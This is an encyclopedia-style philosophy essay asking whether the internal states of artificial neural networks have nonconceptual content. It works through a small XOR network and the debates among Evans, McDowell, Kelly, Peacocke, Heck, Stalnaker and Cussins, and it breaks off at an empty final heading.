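# Whether neural network representations have nonconceptual content

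## Content, concepts and the internal states of networks

Nonconceptual content is content that a mental state can have even if whoever is in the state lacks the concepts needed to specify that content. The usual examples come from perception. A person can see a particular shade of red, and see that it differs from the shades beside it on a paint chart, without having a concept of exactly that shade. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982, as José Bermúdez and Arnon Cahen recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003). In 1990 Adrian Cussins connected it with artificial neural networks, which are computing systems made of many simple interconnected units. Philosophers have since asked whether the internal states of such networks themselves have nonconceptual content.

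### Content and vehicle

When the column of alcohol in a wall thermometer stands at the 20 mark, it represents the air as being at 20 degrees. The thermometer is accurate if the air is at 20 degrees, and inaccurate if the sun is on the bulb and the air is at 14. What the column represents is its content, and the easiest way to state that content is to give the condition under which the column would be accurate. A map has many such conditions at once. If it shows a bridge at the bend of a river, it is accurate in that respect only if there is a bridge at the bend.

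"Content" here is closer to the contents of a newspaper, meaning the information it conveys, than to the contents of a bucket. The comparison comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*. Visual experience seems to have content of this kind too. For example, someone who doesn't realise she is looking into a mirror may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her, and it is natural to call her experience inaccurate.

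Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists the possibility of error among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of representation. But something can mislead people without having content. A car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but the mistake is in your belief, not in the car. Some philosophers take a similar view of experience. Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century that the sensory part of an experience is a mere feeling, and that only the accompanying judgement is about anything.

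Content is also distinct from the physical or computational item that carries it, which philosophers call its vehicle. The alcohol column in a thermometer is red and six centimetres high, but the temperature it represents has neither property. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Physical states of the machine realise numerals, and an interpretation maps the numerals to numbers. The states that represent 2 and 3 cause the machine to enter the state that represents 5. The vehicles cause such transitions, and the machine counts as an adder because the transitions correspond to addition under the interpretation.

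A digital thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can have the same content although they are very different vehicles, so one cannot infer the kind of content from the kind of vehicle alone. Networks compute with long lists of numbers rather than sentences, which is a fact about their vehicles. Further argument is needed to show that what the numbers represent is also unusual.

### Concepts

Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and she can reuse the concept of birds to think that birds have feathers. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Here, a concept is a constituent of thought that its possessor can use in many different thoughts.

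What it takes to possess a concept is disputed. On a strict account, which goes back to Evans, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. Researchers who study animals often ask only whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, which is a much weaker standard. English speakers hear a categorical difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but Shea points out that hearing it does not require a representation of either sound that could figure in deliberate thinking. So, at least on the stricter accounts, sorting things into kinds is not enough for having concepts of those kinds, and a network's ability to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs does not by itself show that it has the concept of a cat.

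Researchers also disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Many philosophers treat concepts as abstract constituents of contents. On this view, mastering a concept is a psychological achievement, but the concept itself, like a number, is not inside anyone's head. Psychologists mostly treat concepts as mental representations, physical items in the thinker that refer to things in the world. Some philosophers agree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* give Jerry Fodor as the example. Psychologists have also used "concept" for the body of information a person holds about something, such as birds, but Shea reserves the term "conception" for that. Philosophers in the abstract tradition therefore count concepts as part of content, while psychologists count them among the vehicles that carry it.

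In the philosophers' usage, the question about a network is whether the content of its states is built out of concepts, while in the psychologists' usage it is whether the network contains representations that work as concepts do. Experiments on networks bear directly on the psychologists' question, but they bear on the philosophers' question only with the help of a theory that connects what a system can do with what its contents are made of.

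### A network with five units

Each unit in a neural network has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The receiving unit adds up the influences that reach it and converts the sum into its own activation by a fixed rule. The simplest rule sets the activation to 1 if the sum is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise.

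Units usually come in layers. Activations on the input layer encode what the network is to process, and activations on the output layer encode its response. There may be one or more layers of hidden units between the two. An activation vector is a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units at one moment.

A network with two input units, two hidden units and one output unit can detect when exactly one of two light sensors, left and right, is lit. Each input is 1 when its sensor is lit and 0 when it is dark. Both inputs connect to both hidden units with a weight of 1. The first hidden unit has a threshold of 0.5, so one lit sensor is enough to switch it on. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both are lit. The first hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

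| Input vector | Sum reaching each hidden unit | Hidden vector | Sum reaching the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden vector is the same whether the left or the right sensor is lit, because by that stage the network has discarded all information the task doesn't require.

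The network cannot do this without hidden units. Suppose the inputs fed the output directly, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* must be at least 0. It must be 1 when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the output will wrongly be 1 when both inputs are 1. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation in 1969 and guessed that nobody would find a way to train networks with hidden units, and funding for the field fell away for more than a decade.

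Training means finding the weights automatically. One early method, the delta rule, changes each weight by

learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit.

Suppose the weight from the second hidden unit to the output had started at 0 instead of −1. With both sensors lit, the output would receive 1 and wrongly switch on. The desired activation is 0, the actual activation is 1 and both hidden units are at 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, each of the two weights therefore changes by 0.3 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −0.3, which makes them 0.7 and −0.3. After this one correction, the network works properly: two lit sensors send 0.4 to the output, which stays off, and a single lit sensor sends 0.7, which switches it on. Real training makes much smaller changes, over many examples and rounds.

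The delta rule cannot adjust the connections into the hidden units, because it needs a desired activation and nobody has specified one for a hidden unit. Backpropagation, the method that revived the field in 1986, works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output and changes the weights to reduce that contribution. It needs units with a smooth activation curve instead of a sharp threshold. The people who build a network decide what its inputs and outputs stand for, but they have to investigate after training what its hidden units stand for, if anything.

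### Distributed and subsymbolic representation

In the small network, the pattern (1, 0) across the two hidden units corresponds to exactly one sensor being lit. Neither unit stands for this on its own. The first is also on when both sensors are lit, as part of the pattern (1, 1). This is distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units does the representing and each unit belongs to many patterns.

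Geometrically, the hidden vector is a point in a plane. Subtracting its second number from its first gives 1 when exactly one sensor is lit and 0 otherwise, so this property corresponds to a direction in the plane, though not to any single unit. Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input that a unit or direction responds to and for the unit or direction itself.

Vectors can also be near to one another or far apart in a way that words cannot. A network that has learned to classify animals from lists of their characteristics will probably still classify an animal as a donkey if the list is slightly wrong for a donkey but nearer to the donkey vector than to any other.

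The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the most influential statement of what this means for theories of mind. The older tradition in cognitive science modelled thought as the manipulation of symbols, with roughly one symbol for each concept that people consciously use to describe a task. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that complex patterns of activity over many units have the meanings of those concepts, and that individual units have finer-grained meanings. He called the activities of single units "subsymbols" and the approach the subsymbolic paradigm. Processing is subsymbolic when it runs over units or patterns that do not correspond one to one with the concepts used to describe the task.

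His example is a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that converts English verbs to the past tense. A person describes the task with the words "go" and "went", but the network has no unit for "go". It represents the word as a pattern of activity over a great many units for small phonetic features, such as roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness.

"Subsymbolic" and "nonconceptual" differ in meaning. Smolensky's distinction compares the meanings of units with the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, and it leaves open whether a system needs concepts to be in its states. On his own account the large patterns do have the semantics of concepts, so someone could accept everything he wrote and conclude that a network's content is nonconceptual at the level of single units and conceptual at the level of patterns. The verb model complicates the question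 further because its designers took the phonetic features from existing linguistic theory, so linguists had concepts for them even though most speakers of English do not. Smolensky himself judged that, for the time being, the semantics of such models was closer to conceptual accounts of a task than to anything known about neurons.

### Deep networks

Today's networks still compute weighted sums and learn by adjusting weights to reduce error. They are much larger than the models of the 1980s and have many more hidden layers, so later layers can build complex features out of simpler ones. Their architecture is also more specialised. As Millière explains in *Philosophy of cognitive science in the age of deep learning*, convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same small filter across the whole picture and so detect a feature wherever it occurs.

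Current language models use transformers, networks that operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their basic training task is to predict the next token in a text. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network first maps each token to a vector that is the same in every context, and that a mechanism called attention then updates this vector at each layer with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. The weights reflect relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". A running language model therefore has an activation vector for every token at every layer, and the vectors at later layers depend heavily on context.

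### Three answers

A hidden activation vector might regularly occur when an image contains a curved edge. Philosophers have three views on what kind of content, if any, it would have.

One answer is that the vector has nonconceptual content. It represents a curved edge, and it is inaccurate if no such edge is there, although the network has no concept of a curve or an edge. Another answer is that the vector has conceptual content, perhaps because patterns of activation in the network recombine as concepts do. A third answer is that the vector has no content at all. The rings in a tree stump vary with the age of the tree, and an onlooker can use them to work out its age, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them. On this answer, the vector is like the rings, and only the researchers treat it as being about edges.

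The answer may differ between networks, and between layers of the same network. It also depends on one's theory of representation, which determines whether a state has content at all, and on what one requires of a concept. The same network's content can count as conceptual under a lenient standard and nonconceptual under a strict one.

Whether a network's states have nonconceptual content matters for consciousness because, on Michael Tye's prominent theory, conscious experience requires such content. If the states had only conceptual content, or none, the network could not be conscious on Tye's theory, however capable it was.

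## What makes content nonconceptual

A woman believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe what makes her belief true as an arrangement of particles, but it would be a mistake to say that she believes anything about particles. She doesn't think of her car that way, and she may not have the concept of a particle. Bermúdez and Cahen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use the term "conceptual constraint" for the general rule that what someone thinks or says must be specified using only concepts that she possesses. Content is nonconceptual if this rule doesn't apply to it.

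Two claims together support the constraint. The first is that a report of what someone believes or perceives should be as faithful as possible to how she apprehends the world. The second is that how she apprehends the world depends on which concepts she possesses. Nonconceptualists usually accept the first claim and deny the second. They think a report that used only her concepts would often leave out something she sees.

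Nonconceptual content can be easy to put into words. Any verbal report uses the concepts of whoever gives it. A vision scientist can use the concepts of hue and saturation to accurately describe how a paint chip looks to a child who has neither concept.

### Evans's account and the generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans used the notion of nonconceptual content to explain how people come to have thoughts about particular things around them. Their perceptual systems, including the sense of bodily position, supply information that Evans took to be nonconceptual. This information is unconscious at first, and becomes conscious when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Most later writers have instead applied the notion to conscious experience itself. Bermúdez and Cahen add that Evans is not always clear whether he means states of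 the person or subpersonal states, such as those of early visual processing. His account also raises the question of whether a system that has the information but no concepts to apply to it can have states with nonconceptual content. According to the autonomy thesis, it can.

Evans's strict standard for having concepts rests on a condition on thought called the generality constraint. Toribio quotes him in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism* as holding that anyone who can think that *a* is F must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. Evans adds that she must also be able to think of other objects that they are F. So if you can think that Mary is tall and that John is intelligent, you can also think that Mary is intelligent and that John is tall. The constraint concerns what someone is able to think,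 not what she believes or finds likely.

Evans's reason for the constraint is that thinking that *a* is F exercises two capacities, the capacity to think of *a* and a conception of what it is to be F. These capacities are separable, so the thinker can use each with others.

Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the constraint. The weak form only describes a pattern in which thoughts a creature can have. The strong form also requires that the creature's separate abilities to think of *a* and to think of things as F explain the pattern. One can imagine a creature that shows the pattern without having these abilities, but it would then be a mystery why learning to think that *a* is G should also enable it to think that *b* is G. Heck argues that thoughts have conceptual content only if they satisfy the strong form, and that this is what Evans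 and his early critics meant. Philosophers also dispute how much recombination concept possession requires. Toribio points out that Evans's followers treat the constraint as a necessary truth about thinking, while Fodor treats it as a contingent truth about actual thinkers.

### The argument from fineness of grain

The best-known argument that perception escapes the conceptual constraint concerns colour. Suppose a woman who is no expert on colour looks at two very similar red paint chips. Call their shades red27 and red29. The argument then runs as follows:

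1. When the chips lie side by side, they look different to her, so her experience represents each as having its own specific shade.
2. To specify accurately how the chips look to her, one has to use the concepts *red27* and *red29*, or others equally specific.
3. She has the concept *red*, and perhaps *scarlet*, but she has neither *red27* nor *red29*.
4. So her experience has content that one cannot specify with the concepts she possesses, and this content is nonconceptual.

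She will correctly judge that both chips are red, but she bases this judgement on experiences that are much more specific. Evans doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as there are shades she can tell apart. According to Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, people can discriminate around ten million colours, while English has eleven basic colour words.

As Mandik goes on to argue, the comparison is less damaging than it looks because it counts only concepts that match a single common word. People can also combine concepts, and a finite stock could yield a vast number of combinations. Someone without the concept *vermilion* might conceptualise a shade as more red than orange, or as more orange than blood-red, and one chip as darker than the other. But the thought that one chip is darker than the other doesn't specify which shades they are. To single out red27 in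 this way, the woman would need a good many reference points close to it, and it's not obvious that an ordinary perceiver has them.

### McDowell's reply: "that shade"

John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994) that the woman does have the concepts. Evans had considered only general concepts, the kind that colour names express. But someone looking at a chip can also think of its colour as "that shade". This demonstrative concept refers to whatever shade is in front of her, so her concepts can be as fine-grained as her experience. When she sees the chip and judges it to be red, she moves from a more determinate conceptual content to a less determinate one.

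McDowell had a reason, largely unrelated to colour, for wanting to show that experience has conceptual content. People's experiences give them reasons for their beliefs, and McDowell held that only something with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief. If he is right, experience must have conceptual content, at least in creatures whose beliefs rest on what they perceive. Nonconceptualists answer that a state can support a belief without having the same kind of content as the belief.

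The phrase "that shade" soon drew an objection because it contains the general concept of a shade. Christopher Peacocke, quoted in *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*, argued that "that shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are three different conceptual contents, and that it is implausible that exactly one of them features in the experience. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McDowell responded in 1998 by changing the demonstrative to "is coloured thus", which doesn't need the general concept.

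### The re-identification objection

McDowell accepted that a capacity isn't conceptual if a person can use it only while the sample is in view, so he required a recognitional capacity that lasts beyond the experience, if only briefly. In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, Kelly (2001) used this requirement to argue against him. Under what Kelly calls the re-identification condition, a person possesses a demonstrative concept of something only if she can consistently identify it again as falling under that concept. She can make mistakes, but she must do better than chance.

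Kelly motivates the condition with a thought experiment. A subject sees a triangle on the left and a square on the right, and consistently reports that they differ. The experimenter then shows him the same triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on the left. He answers yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we'd have to conclude that the subject never had the concept he would have expressed by pointing to the triangle and saying "that shape".

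The shapes could be replaced with chips in two similar shades of green. We can easily imagine someone who always tells the chips apart when they are side by side, but answers at random when shown one of them again alone. This person experiences the two shades as different but, on McDowell's own condition, lacks demonstrative concepts of them. Kelly's argument requires only that such a person be possible, because McDowell claims that experience *must* be conceptual.

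Diana Raffman had given an empirical version of the argument in 1995. People can tell some pairs of colours apart when they see them together but not when a delay separates them. Mandik (2010) points out that her argument depends on two assumptions, one about how memory constrains concept possession and one about what people experience when they see such colours one after the other. The second assumption is open to question, because people who see the colours together may experience a difference between them rather than each exact shade. Kelly considers a similar reply to his own argument and admits that he isn't sure how to answer it.

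Conceptualists can also reject the memory requirement. In 2005 Bill Brewer, who had defended a view like McDowell's, suggested revising it, and in 2006 Philippe Chuard argued that no version of it is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. Kelly himself observes that someone looking at a colour can think that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a Burgundy wine, so her concept of it already seems to satisfy Evans's generality constraint. Conceptualists can therefore keep that constraint and drop the memory requirement, but they then have to explain why Kelly's subject with the triangle counts as having a concept.

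### The priority objection

Another objection does not depend on memory. In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), Heck argued that experience comes before demonstrative concepts in the order of explanation. The woman can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If her experience explains how she comes to have the concept, then her having the concept can't explain what her experience represents. Joseph Levine later made the same argument about pointing, saying that you don't know what you are demonstrating unless you already see the colour.

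Peacocke develops this thought in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001). A person who hears a clarinet for the first time may think "That's beautiful" of its timbre before acquiring the general concept of timbre. People could also introduce new demonstratives for the textures and colours at particular locations. They don't have these demonstratives, but their experience already has the fine detail that would make them possible. Peacocke thinks it implausible to identify that detail with any of the concepts it makes available.

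Brewer replies that experiencing a colour sample consists in entertaining a content that includes the demonstrative concept of its shade, so the experience and the concept are not separate things, one causing the other. This avoids the circle, but it leaves nothing in the experience that could explain how anyone acquires the demonstrative concept. Adina Roskies has argued that without nonconceptual perception, we could explain how people learn observational concepts only by accepting an implausible amount of innate knowledge.

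Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez have pointed out that even if McDowell and Brewer are right about demonstrative concepts, they have shown only that the woman has a concept for every shade she sees. To establish that experience is conceptual, McDowell and Brewer also need to show that she could not see the shades without those concepts.

In *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, Kelly complains that the debate has overemphasised fineness of grain. He prefers to argue for nonconceptual content from the way experience depends on its situation, rather than from colour discrimination. When part of a wall is in sunlight and part is in shade, a viewer can see that it is the same colour throughout and still experience the two parts differently. "That colour" refers to the same colour in both places, so it cannot capture the difference. Peacocke agrees with Kelly's conclusion but thinks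 a conceptualist could capture the difference with concepts of illumination.

### Peacocke's scenario content

The arguments so far concern what nonconceptual content is not. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke proposed a positive account of it for perception, which he called scenario content. One specifies the scenario content of an experience in four steps:

1. Choose an origin and axes in the perceiver's body, such as a point in the chest and the directions front, left and up.
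2. For each point around her that she can discriminate from its neighbours, state whether her experience represents a surface there. If it does, state the orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation of that surface.
3. Collect all the ways of filling out the space around her that agree with these values.
4. Count the experience as correct if the space around her is in fact filled out in one of these ways, and as incorrect otherwise.

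Suppose someone seems to see a flat red27 wall two metres in front of her. The content of her experience is the collection of spaces that have a red27 wall in that position, whatever is inside the wall or behind it. A space with a red29 wall there is not in the collection, so her experience is inaccurate if the wall is really red29. A theorist may describe these spaces using metres and a colour chart, but the description is not part of the content, and giving the distance in inches would pick out the same collection. The perceiver doesn't need the concept of a metre or of red27, and the content is as fine-grained as her perceptual discrimination.

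Scenario content does not capture every difference between experiences. A person can see a square tilted by 45 degrees as a tilted square or as an upright diamond, and the two experiences differ. But their scenario content is the same, because the same surface occupies the same points in both cases.

A square has four lines of symmetry, two that bisect its sides and two that bisect its angles. Peacocke suggests that someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about the first pair, while someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about the second. To accommodate this difference, he adds a second layer of content, which he calls proto-propositional content. Like a proposition, it attributes properties and relations to objects, but its constituents are the objects, properties and relations themselves, not concepts of them. A perceiver can therefore have either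 experience without the concept of symmetry, or of a side or an angle.

Tye accounts for the example differently. Peacocke holds that someone can perceive the same shape in different *ways*, and that these ways belong to the content of her experience. Tye wants content to include only properties that things appear to have. He suggests that the experience also represents the figure as tilted when it looks like a square, and as upright when it looks like a diamond. The content is nonconceptual on either account, since someone can see a figure as upright without having the concept of being upright.

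Scenario content is not a good model for all nonconceptual content. Linguists credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, and most speakers lack the concepts that linguists use to state them. If that knowledge has content, it is a good candidate for nonconceptual content. But one cannot specify a rule of grammar by describing how the space around someone's body is filled.

### The state view and the content view

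The argument about paint chips has a gap between its last premise and its conclusion. If the woman sees red27 without having the concept *red27*, then she doesn't need that concept to be in that perceptual state, but this doesn't obviously establish what kind of content the state has.

Heck drew attention to the gap in 2000 by distinguishing two views. On the state view, a perceptual state is nonconceptual because someone can be in it without possessing the concepts that specify its content. On the content view, perceptual states have a different kind of content from beliefs. Suppose a colour expert believes that a chip is red27, while a novice merely sees its shade. On the state view, the belief and the experience can have the same content and differ only in that the belief requires the concept red27. The content view rules this out because the novice's experience has something like scenario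 content, whereas the expert's belief has content composed of concepts.

The state view can easily explain how people can believe the very thing they see, as we ordinarily suppose they can, because it allows seeing and believing to have the same kind of content. It also avoids McDowell's worry about how experience can justify belief, at least to the extent that the worry depends on a difference in kinds of content. Alex Byrne, Jeff Speaks and Thomas Crowther have argued that the usual arguments for nonconceptual content support at most the state view. Heck agrees about the argument from fineness of grain, and calls it a complete non sequitur if it is meant to establish the content view.

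Others have argued that anyone who accepts the state view will end up accepting the content view too. Bermúdez (2007) asks why beliefs should require concepts if perceptions do not. The natural explanation is that beliefs have a different kind of content, but the state view cannot use that explanation. Bermúdez and Cahen argue that appealing to the different roles of beliefs and perceptions in a person's mental life restates the problem, because it does not explain why only one of these roles depends on concepts. Appealing to what perception feels like does not help either, because nobody has shown why a state with no particular feel should require concepts.

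Josefa Toribio reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by returning to the demand for faithfulness. A specification of content should respect how a creature apprehends the world, which depends on its cognitive capacities. So if a creature has no conceptual capacities, it would be wrong to attribute conceptual content to its states.

Laura Duhau defended the distinction against these arguments in 2014, and it seems to survive them. Bermúdez's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat it. For example, beliefs may require concepts, whatever kind of content they have, because they must combine with one another in inference. Toribio's argument depends on the demand for faithfulness, which some theories of content reject. It also applies most clearly to creatures without concepts, and does not settle the case of an expert who has the concept *red27* and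 is looking at a red27 chip.

In the blog post *Yes, We Can*, Eva Schmidt defends a version of the state view on which a state is nonconceptual if one can be in it without *exercising* all the concepts that specify its content. Even an expert who possesses all those concepts can therefore be in a nonconceptual state. Schmidt then argues from the state view to the content view. When someone infers from "this cat is orange" and "cats are animals" that some animals are orange, whether the inference justifies its conclusion depends on which concepts she exercises and how she combines them, so we should attribute contents to her beliefs that reflect this structure. If an experience does not involve exercising concepts, we have no such reason to give it structured content. Schmidt thinks we should instead go by how things look to the perceiver, which leads to scenario content.

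### From structure to content

Heck's own argument for the content view starts from the structure of representations. People find their way around a city with the help of a cognitive map, a mental representation of where things are. There is no unique way to divide the map's content into a conjunction of statements such as "the museum is north of the river" and "the station is east of the museum". Unlike statements, maps also cannot be negated or combined into disjunctions. When someone discovers that she has put the museum in the wrong place on her map, moving it changes its relations to many other places at once. Heck concludes that the content of a map is a spatial distribution rather than a structured proposition, and that the content of visual experience is similar.

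Toribio defends a restricted form of this inference from the kind of vehicle to the kind of content, which may look like a mistake. If we attribute content to explain how a creature thinks and acts, then structural features of its representations are relevant to the kind of content they have, provided those features contribute to the explanation. For example, the difference between a map and a list of sentences helps explain how someone corrects a mistake about where things are, but the difference between a digital and an alcohol thermometer doesn't help explain what people do with a temperature reading.

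On this approach, whether a state has conceptual content is partly an empirical question. One can resist the approach by using "concept" in a weaker sense. Some philosophers hold that to possess the concept *horse* is just to be able to have beliefs about horses, so for them it is almost trivial that beliefs have conceptual content. Heck regards this as a dispute about words, but argues that the weaker usage obscures what Evans and McDowell disagreed about.

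### Stalnaker's possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker's theory of content removes the contrast. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On this theory, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. To believe that Norman shot Susan is to take the actual world to be one of those in which he did. The content of a perception is likewise the set of worlds in which the perception is correct.

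Stalnaker treats content as a set of possible worlds, which does not have concepts as constituents. Few believers have the concepts needed to describe their beliefs as sets of worlds, so on his view the conceptual constraint fails for beliefs as well as perceptions, and all content is nonconceptual. He reaches this result by giving up the demand for faithfulness, the part of the case for the constraint that other nonconceptualists keep. The thought that bachelors are unmarried men and the thought that unmarried men are unmarried men have the same content because they are true in exactly the same worlds, even if someone thinks of the two differently.

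If Stalnaker is right, perception and belief have the same kind of content. But belief may require concepts that perception doesn't, so the two can still differ on the state view, though not on the content view. The same would be true if all content were conceptual.

Heck objects that sets of worlds are too coarse to explain what people do. Logically equivalent beliefs are true in the same worlds, but someone may act on one and not on the other. Sets of worlds also don't naturally explain why someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can recombine the parts of those thoughts. Stalnaker's theory therefore faces considerable difficulties. If we accept it anyway, the claim that a network has nonconceptual content adds nothing to the claim that it has content.

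### What to ask about a network state

We can return to the hidden activation vector that occurs when an image contains a curved edge, and assume that it represents the edge. Each view has a different criterion for whether its content is nonconceptual.

| View | Question about the vector | Answer that makes it nonconceptual |
|---|---|---|
| State view, possession | Can the network be in this state without possessing the concepts *curved* and *edge*? | Yes |
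| State view, exercise | Can the network be in this state without exercising those concepts? | Yes |
| Content view, on Heck's account | Does the content have recombinable constituents, and does the structure of the network's representations explain the recombination? | No |
| Stalnaker's theory | As a question about kinds of content, none. Only the state questions remain. | All content is nonconceptual |

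The possession question has a trivial answer for a system with no concepts at all. A wall thermometer represents the air as being at 20 degrees without possessing the concept of a degree, but it is hardly in the same position as the woman with the paint chips. Bermúdez and Cahen avoid this problem by defining dependence on concepts only for subjects that think and perceive, so applying their definition to a network would first require showing that the network thinks and perceives. In a network that does have concepts, the exercise question can have different answers at different layers. For example, an early layer might detect edges without drawing on a concept that the network uses in a later layer.

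Heck's question calls for two kinds of evidence. Testing whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar elements bears on the weak form of the generality constraint. The strong form also requires an explanation of that success, so researchers must find out whether separate, reusable parts of the network's processing produce it.

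## Cussins's proposal and the network that learned a map

Heck's test starts from a standard for conceptual content and checks whether a system meets it. Adrian Cussins instead wanted to start from content that requires no concepts and explain how a thinker could come to have concepts. He thought neural networks were the right kind of machinery for this. In the early 1990s, Ron Chrisley and Andy Holland at the University of Sussex trained a small network to study how concepts might develop in this way.

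### Why classical models start with concepts

A symbolic program for serving coffee might contain a symbol for a mug, another for being full, and rules for combining them. The program can then get from "the mug is full" to "stop pouring". Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, argued that classical cognitive science took this arrangement from logic, where one first defines a syntax for combining symbols and then a semantics that assigns them meanings. As a result, classical explanations are what he called conceptualist. They describe how concepts relate to one another and to the sensors and effectors that connect a system to its surroundings. Cussins considered such explanations inappropriate for connectionism as Smolensky understood it, since Smolensky's units do not correspond to the concepts used to describe a task.

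A theory of this kind can describe how someone reasons with the concepts she has, but it takes those concepts for granted, so it is not well suited to explaining how a child acquires her first concepts or how concepts evolved. Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, adds that much of our intelligence seems to consist in moving between ways of conceptualising a problem rather than drawing inferences within one. The paper develops his alternative at length, revising the 1990 version because he now wanted a theory that takes neither the mind nor the world as given.

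### Specifying content by abilities

One can describe gold as the yellow, shiny stuff in the river bed or as the substance with atomic number 79. Both descriptions pick out gold, but the second has a privileged place in physical theory because it reveals what gold is. Cussins calls a theoretically privileged description a canonical specification and asks what the canonical specification of a mental content should be.

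Nearly all theories of content specify it by referring to the things that make it correct or incorrect. If someone looks at a coffee mug and thinks that it is full, these things are the mug and its being full. Cussins calls them the realm of reference. The person can also reach for the mug, track it if it moves, and notice changes in it. These abilities, with the bodily mechanisms behind them, belong to what Cussins calls the realm of embodiment. He credits Evans with the insight that a theorist can canonically specify some contents by referring to such abilities.

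One objection is that her abilities can't give the content of what she sees, because whether there is a mug on the table doesn't depend on anyone's ability to grasp it. Cussins replies that this assumes that specifying a content means specifying the conditions under which it is true. If a specification can instead capture the content's significance for the subject, it can refer to her abilities without making the content's truth depend on them. The content isn't itself an ability, just as the content of a thought about a mug isn't a mug. Her abilities are available to her in experience as knowledge of how to act.

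You know how to raise your left hand to a point several inches above your right ear, and you can imagine the stages of the movement. A description of how to do it would be long and clumsy, but you don't need one to have the knowledge. Cussins thinks seeing a mug as within reach is similar. Peacocke, by contrast, specifies scenario content by its conditions of correctness.

### Content without truth conditions

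Suppose an animal has these abilities with respect to the mug but no understanding of mugs, liquids or tables, and no other contentful states. Cussins thinks the animal doesn't perceive the mug, because nothing presents the mug to it as independent of its own abilities and position. Content that presents something as independent in this way is objective, and a sign of objectivity is that the animal could be wrong about the thing. This animal is aware only of how to move in response to changes around it.

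Evans dealt with such cases by treating nonconceptual information as input to a system that applies concepts. Cussins can't do this, because he wants to explain concepts without assuming them. He needs a kind of representation that does not yet involve objects, and he models it on what P. F. Strawson called feature-placing sentences, such as "it is snowing" or "jam here". To use "jam here" correctly, a speaker must be sensitive to jam but needn't be able to count jams or recognise the same jam again. These features are ingredients of experience, and Cussins warns against confusing them with the features that connectionists attribute to units.

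Cussins's example is a simple marine animal that can only move forwards or backwards. It is sensitive to whether the water in front of it or behind it is warm or cold, and bubbly or clear. A theorist can describe its experience with eight sentences, such as "warm in front" and "bubbly behind". For this animal, the significance of "in front" comes entirely from its connection with moving forwards, and the term doesn't identify a place. Cussins says that the sentences have assent conditions (the conditions that bring about the corresponding response) but no truth conditions.

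His argument for this last claim starts from the premise that a sentence that can be true can also be false, so combining it with its denial should produce a contradiction. But for a creature that merely places features, "wet here" and "not wet here" do not contradict each other, because "here" only indicates a general area, and part of that area may be wet and part dry. A contradiction requires a bounded region that has or lacks the feature throughout. Evans had made a similar point about rabbits. Several brown rabbits may sit so that their white tails form one rabbit-sized white patch, yet nobody would say "white rabbit", because using that phrase correctly requires sensitivity to where one rabbit ends.

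A critic could answer that "wet here" does have a truth condition, since it is true when something in the general area is wet. Cussins would say that we can state this condition but the animal cannot grasp it, and he holds that an account of a language should attribute to its users no more than they understand. So the dispute again depends on whether an account must be faithful to how a creature apprehends the world.

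A more serious difficulty is that most theories of representation hold that a state has content only if it can be accurate or inaccurate, and on that view it's doubtful that the marine animal's states have content. Cussins recognises the danger that practice without any standard of correctness is "mere physiology and physics". He answers that specifying such states by abilities counts as specifying content because it helps to explain how objective content arises. The case for the first stage therefore depends on the success of the later ones. Cussins says that he aims to show that such a theory is possible, not to argue that we should adopt it.

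### From routes to concepts

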